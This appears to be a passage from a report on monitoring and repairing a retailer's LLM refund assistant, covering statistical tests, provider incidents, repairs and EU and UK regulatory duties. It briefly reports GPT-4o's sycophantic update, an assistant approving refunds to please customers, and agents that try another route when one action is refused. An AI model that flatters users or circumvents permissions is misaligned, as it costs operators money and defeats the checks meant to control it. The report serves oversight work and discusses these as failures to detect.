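The calculation assumes that the retailer tests its data once, after 37 days, but a manager will want an update every week. If the retailer tests each week's labels separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changes (1 − 0.95⁵²). Testing all the labels collected so far each week produces fewer false alarms, because each test shares most of its data with the last, but the risk of at least one is still about 25% after 20 tests.

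A *sequential test* allows repeated checks as data come in. A well-known example is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest as a possible improvement to their monitoring of log-probabilities. To detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%, the retailer starts a score at 0. Each wrong decision in the sample adds 0.405, the natural logarithm of 0.06/0.04, and each correct one subtracts 0.021, the natural logarithm of 0.96/0.94. The score can't fall below 0, so a long good period doesn't hide a later problem.

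If the error rate stays at 4%, an alarm set at 4.2 will give about one false alarm a year, according to a standard approximation. If the rate rises to 6%, the alarm will go off after about 15 days on average. The chart is faster than the 37-day comparison partly because it treats the 4% as exactly known. If the normal rate is really 5%, which the retailer's 1,000 earlier labels don't rule out, there will be a false alarm about every six weeks. The retailer should therefore set the starting rate from as many labels as it can collect.

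### Failures that providers' own checks missed

Providers have far more data than the retailer, but their monitoring can also miss problems. Anthropic's problems in 2025 came from three overlapping bugs. The first sent some short requests to servers configured for very long inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected. Anthropic reports that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

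The retailer would have struggled to detect this too. At 0.8%, the bug would have affected eight of its requests a day. Even if the assistant had got all eight wrong, its error rate would have risen only to about 4.8%, and the retailer would have needed more than 10,000 labels from each period to detect the change. A test with 15 short prompts would have had only an 11% chance of including a misrouted request. Another bug was easier to spot because it occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A simple check for unexpected characters would catch that, and Anthropic has since added a similar one.

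On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It also hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

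A retailer that judged its assistant by customer ratings could make the same mistake, since customers are likely to be pleased when the assistant approves refunds they aren't entitled to. The share of requests approved is a better warning sign. If it is normally 80% and jumps to 85% of 1,000 requests in one day, the jump is very unlikely to be due to chance, and staff can start reading the approvals the next morning.

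## Responding to failures without retraining

Suppose one Tuesday the assistant approves 85% of refund requests instead of the usual 80%. If all 50 extra approvals are wrong, they cost the retailer up to $10,000 a day. Nobody knows yet whether the model changed, the retailer's own software changed, or more customers than usual had valid claims. The retailer can't retrain the model, but it can limit the damage immediately and look for the cause afterwards.

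### Containing the failure

Refunds wait in a queue for four hours before payment, so staff can freeze the queue and set the action gate to hold every new decision. Reviewing the 600 decisions that the assistant normally settles alone each day costs $2,400. If staff catch 70% of the errors, they save up to $7,000 of the $10,000. On money alone, the hold is worthwhile if there is more than about a one-in-three chance that the extra approvals are wrong, so the retailer shouldn't wait for proof.

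People then have to handle the held cases. At eight minutes each, 600 more cases a day take 80 hours, or ten extra clerks. Without the extra clerks, a three-day stop leaves 1,800 customers waiting, and a team that clears 100 extra cases a day needs 18 days to catch up. The retailer therefore needs a fallback that it has prepared and tested in advance. For example, ordinary code could refund any unopened item that the warehouse scanned within 30 days of purchase. If the evidence suggests that a new model caused the failure, the retailer can also return to the old one, provided it is still available.

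Before anyone edits anything, staff should copy the logs for the affected days somewhere they won't be automatically deleted. They should also save the instructions, policy pages, tool definitions and thresholds that were in use when the failure occurred. Without a copy of the old instructions, staff may never be able to reproduce the failure.

### Reproducing the failure and finding its cause

Because the model's output varies, one good answer on a rerun proves little. If the assistant fails on a request 40% of the time, a single rerun will look fine 60% of the time, and five reruns will all look fine 8% of the time. For a failure that occurs in 10% of runs, staff need 29 reruns, costing 32 cents in total, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The reruns should use the order record from the log, because the live record now shows that the customer has had a refund.

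Staff can then change one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Change for the rerun | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Remove one part of the message, such as a threat to complain | The decision changes |
| Supplied documents | Use last month's policy page | The errors disappear |
| Instructions | Restore the previous wording | The errors disappear |
| Tool | Enter the order details by hand | The errors disappear |
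| Model version | Send the request to an earlier version | The errors disappear |
| The check itself | Have two people label the cases without seeing the decisions | They agree with the assistant |

For 20 affected requests, running the original setup and the first five changes five times each takes 600 calls, or $6.60.

Suppose the extra approvals disappear only when last month's policy page is restored. The retailer has published a new page giving loyalty-scheme members 60 days to return goods, and its document search has been supplying that page for every customer. Correcting the search fixes the problem. Telling the model to be stricter would have brought the approval rate back to 80%, but partly by making it refuse valid claims from members.

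Causes can also combine. A new model may obey an ambiguous sentence that the old one ignored, so restoring either the old model or the old wording removes the errors. The retailer would then do better to rewrite the sentence than to depend on a model the provider will eventually retire.

### Comparing the repairs

The speeds below are rough estimates for a system like the retailer's.

| Repair | Speed | Reliability | Side effects |
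|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Minutes | Make the failure less likely but can't rule it out | May change decisions on unrelated requests |
| Retrieval (which documents the model receives) | Hours to days | Good if a wrong or missing document caused the failure | May supply different passages for other requests |
| Rules in code | Hours to days | Exact for the cases they cover | Block valid exceptions that nobody thought of |
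| Thresholds | Minutes | Catch only errors made with low confidence | More cases for staff |
| Permissions | Minutes to hours | Firmly limit the harm but don't improve decisions | Stop some legitimate actions |
| Another model | Days to weeks | May remove the failure but brings others | The retailer has to repeat its tests |
| Narrower scope | Minutes to hours | Good if software can recognise the excluded cases | Staff take over those cases |
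| Withdrawal | Minutes | Ends the model's errors | Staff take over everything, and make errors of their own |

The evidence on how well these repairs work is mostly indirect. In the TRAC experiments, agents broke some rules even with reminders, and the teams interviewed about agents in production had trouble when they upgraded models. A permission has to cover every route to the same result, because an agent that is refused one route may try another.

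It usually makes sense to first limit harm quickly, such as by tightening permissions or narrowing the model's scope, and later replace that limit with a fix for the cause. The temporary limit needs an owner and an end date, or it may stay in place for years.

### Working through one repair

The retailer also wants to reduce its ordinary 4% error rate. Staff read the 20 failures from the 500-case test and add an instruction telling the assistant to quote the relevant policy clause before it decides. They then rerun the same 500 cases.

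| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 468 | 12 | 480 |
| Wrong before | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 486 | 14 | 500 |

The instruction fixes 18 of the 20 failures but breaks 12 of the 480 cases that had passed, so the error rate falls from 4.0% to 2.8%. If staff had rerun only the 20 failures, they would have reported a 90% success rate and missed the 12 new errors. The 1.2-point improvement could also be due to chance. If the instruction made no overall difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 would occur about 36% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in error rate runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 0.9.

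The count also gives every error equal weight. Of the original 20 errors, 12 were wrongful payments and 8 were wrongful refusals. If the two remaining failures are both wrongful payments, the value of the repair depends on which kinds of error occurred in the 12 newly broken cases.

| | Wrongful payments | Wrongful refusals | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| After, if the assistant refused 12 valid claims | 2 | 12 | 14 |
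| After, if the assistant paid 12 excluded claims | 14 | 0 | 14 |

If the 12 are refusals, wrongful payments fall from 24 a day to 4, saving up to $4,000 a day before any later checks. But eight more customers a day have to appeal, and the upper end of the interval for wrongful refusals rises to 4.1%, just over the retailer's 4% limit. If the 12 are payments, the retailer loses up to $800 a day more than before, even though there are fewer errors. Staff should also rerun the 300 impostor cases, because paying even one impostor could matter more than the six errors the instruction removed.

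Staff wrote the instruction after studying the 20 failures, so it may work better on those cases than on new ones. Suppose it fixes only half the failures among new requests and still breaks passing cases at the same rate. In 500 new cases, 10 of the expected 20 failures would remain and 12 new ones would appear, making 22. The instruction must fix more than 12 in every 20 failures to reduce the total. Some of the apparent fixes are also due to chance, since if staff reran the unchanged assistant, about six of the failed cases would pass and about six others would fail.

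The retailer therefore needs fresh cases. If the true effect is as large as the first result, a test on about 3,300 new requests has an 80% chance of detecting it. Staff would need to label only the requests on which the old and new versions disagree, about 200 of them. The test would cost about $800 in staff time and $73 in model calls.

A rule in code might do better than the instruction. Suppose eight of the 20 failures were refunds for engraved goods, which are marked in the order record. If the gate holds all such requests for staff, and staff decide them correctly, 12 errors remain instead of 14, and no case that passed before now fails. Fixing eight cases and breaking none is much stronger evidence of an improvement (p = 0.008) than fixing 18 and breaking 12. If 20 such requests arrive each day, having staff read them costs $80 a day.

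### Faults that operators can't repair

An operator can work around a fault in the weights if its software can recognise the affected requests or check the answers without relying on the model. For example, a retailer's software can easily recognise requests about engraved goods. But if the assistant can't tell a manufacturing defect from ordinary wear in a photograph, an instruction is unlikely to give it that skill, so the retailer has to have staff or a different model judge the photographs.

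Faults are hardest to work around when each decision looks reasonable on its own. In the example from the first section, changing only the customer's name lowered approvals from 92 in 100 to 71. Staff who read one refusal at a time would see nothing wrong. The retailer can delete the name before the request reaches the model, but the email address or writing style may have the same effect. If tests still show a gap after the retailer has removed every clue it can find, the assistant shouldn't decide refunds.

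Cost alone rarely justifies withdrawal, because the retailer has to compare the assistant with whatever would replace it. If staff decided the 600 automatic cases, they would cost $2,400 a day and get about 30 wrong. At $200 per wrong decision, the total would be $8,400 a day, so staff would be cheaper only if the assistant got more than about 42 of the 600 (7%) wrong. The retailer has better grounds for withdrawal if the errors are irreversible or unlawful, or if staff can neither reproduce a serious failure nor put a limit on how often it happens. It should also write down what the assistant must achieve before it returns, ideally before complaints about the extra work begin.

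### Telling customers and the provider

After the repair, the retailer can rerun every request from the affected days. For three days, that means 3,000 requests at a total cost of $33. Staff then read the requests where the decision changed, and the retailer pays customers whose valid claims it refused, without waiting for them to appeal.

If the fault seems to lie with the model or the provider's service, the retailer should report it to the provider. The report should include the model name that the API returned, the request numbers and times, the settings, and the share of runs that failed before and after the fault appeared. The provider's engineers may not be able to look up the original conversations. The retailer can replace the customer's details with invented ones if the failure still occurs with them. It doesn't have to understand the cause before reporting a failure, and in some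 industries it is legally required to report before then.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets out duties for *deployers*, roughly what this report calls operators, of *high-risk* systems. High-risk uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A refund assistant probably isn't one, but the retailer would have to check again if it used the same model to screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text as it stood in May 2026. Among other things, deployers must:

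- follow the system's instructions for use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise
- suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay
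- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
- tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, if the use is one of those listed in the Act's Annex III

The duty to suspend begins when there is reason to suspect a risk, so during an incident, suspension cannot wait until the cause is proven. The log requirement could conflict with the plan to delete customers' messages after a few months. Financial institutions that follow EU rules on internal governance count as meeting the monitoring duty.

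In the Act, the "provider" is whoever supplies the high-risk system, who may not be the company that trained the model. An operator that builds its own recruitment tool around a rented model may therefore be both provider and deployer, and so have heavier duties.

None of these obligations apply to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those under the product laws in Annex I, such as an AI component in a regulated product, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The general date had been 2 August 2026, according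 to Cuatrecasas. Operators should check the amended text of Article 26 before relying on the list above, since the Omnibus changed more than the dates.

### The UK regulator's examples

The UK has chosen to rely on its existing rules. The Financial Conduct Authority's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement among regulated firms. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). It covers AI that firms buy as well as AI they build, and firms remain responsible for the results of both.

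Firms could have prepared for several of the reported failures. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) describes one firm that had to redesign its product when the provider retired the underlying model, and another that had designed its service not to depend on a single provider. Some firms relied on vendors' assurances without testing them. Others introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged. Other firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

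The FCA also warns firms against relying too heavily on a person to stop poor outcomes, according to the law-firm summary in Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). If people repeatedly have to intervene, the firm should consider changing the model or using it differently. The retailer, for example, has reason to write a rule if a clerk corrects the same final-sale error every day.

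These cases illustrate what the regulator considers good practice, but they don't measure how much those practices reduce failures. Because they are brief accounts of selected firms, they also can't show how common each problem is.

Firms will also have to report serious AI failures and near-misses under the FCA's current rules for major incidents, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). If the retailer were a bank, a near-miss might be a $20,000 refund that the assistant proposed and the gate blocked. A firm that logs only completed payments would have no record of it to report, so it needs to log blocked actions too.

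### Whether providers must give notice

Operators can't count on hearing about a change before it affects them. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to inform providers about risks and incidents, but it doesn't require providers to inform deployers. Article 20 does require the provider of a high-risk system to inform deployers when it corrects, withdraws or recalls that system for breaking the Act's rules. That duty doesn't cover every model update, and it wouldn't help a retailer whose refund assistant isn't high-risk.

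Most operators have a right to be told about model updates only if their contract gives them one. According to Mondaq, the FCA recommends that firms consider strengthening their contractual rights to hear from key model vendors about disruptive updates, and that they plan how to leave a provider they depend on. A small retailer may have little power to negotiate such terms.

Providers often publish retirement dates and accounts of incidents, but these can arrive late or not at all. Anthropic published its full account of the 2025 bugs 43 days after the first one began to affect answers. When researchers asked four providers about suspected model changes, none gave details.

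If the retailer can negotiate, it should ask for notice of planned changes and incidents, and for continued access to the old version while it tests the new one. Thirty days would be enough to compare the two on live requests and label the cases where they disagree. The provider may have to release security fixes sooner, and for those the retailer needs its own regression set and a fallback that works without the provider.
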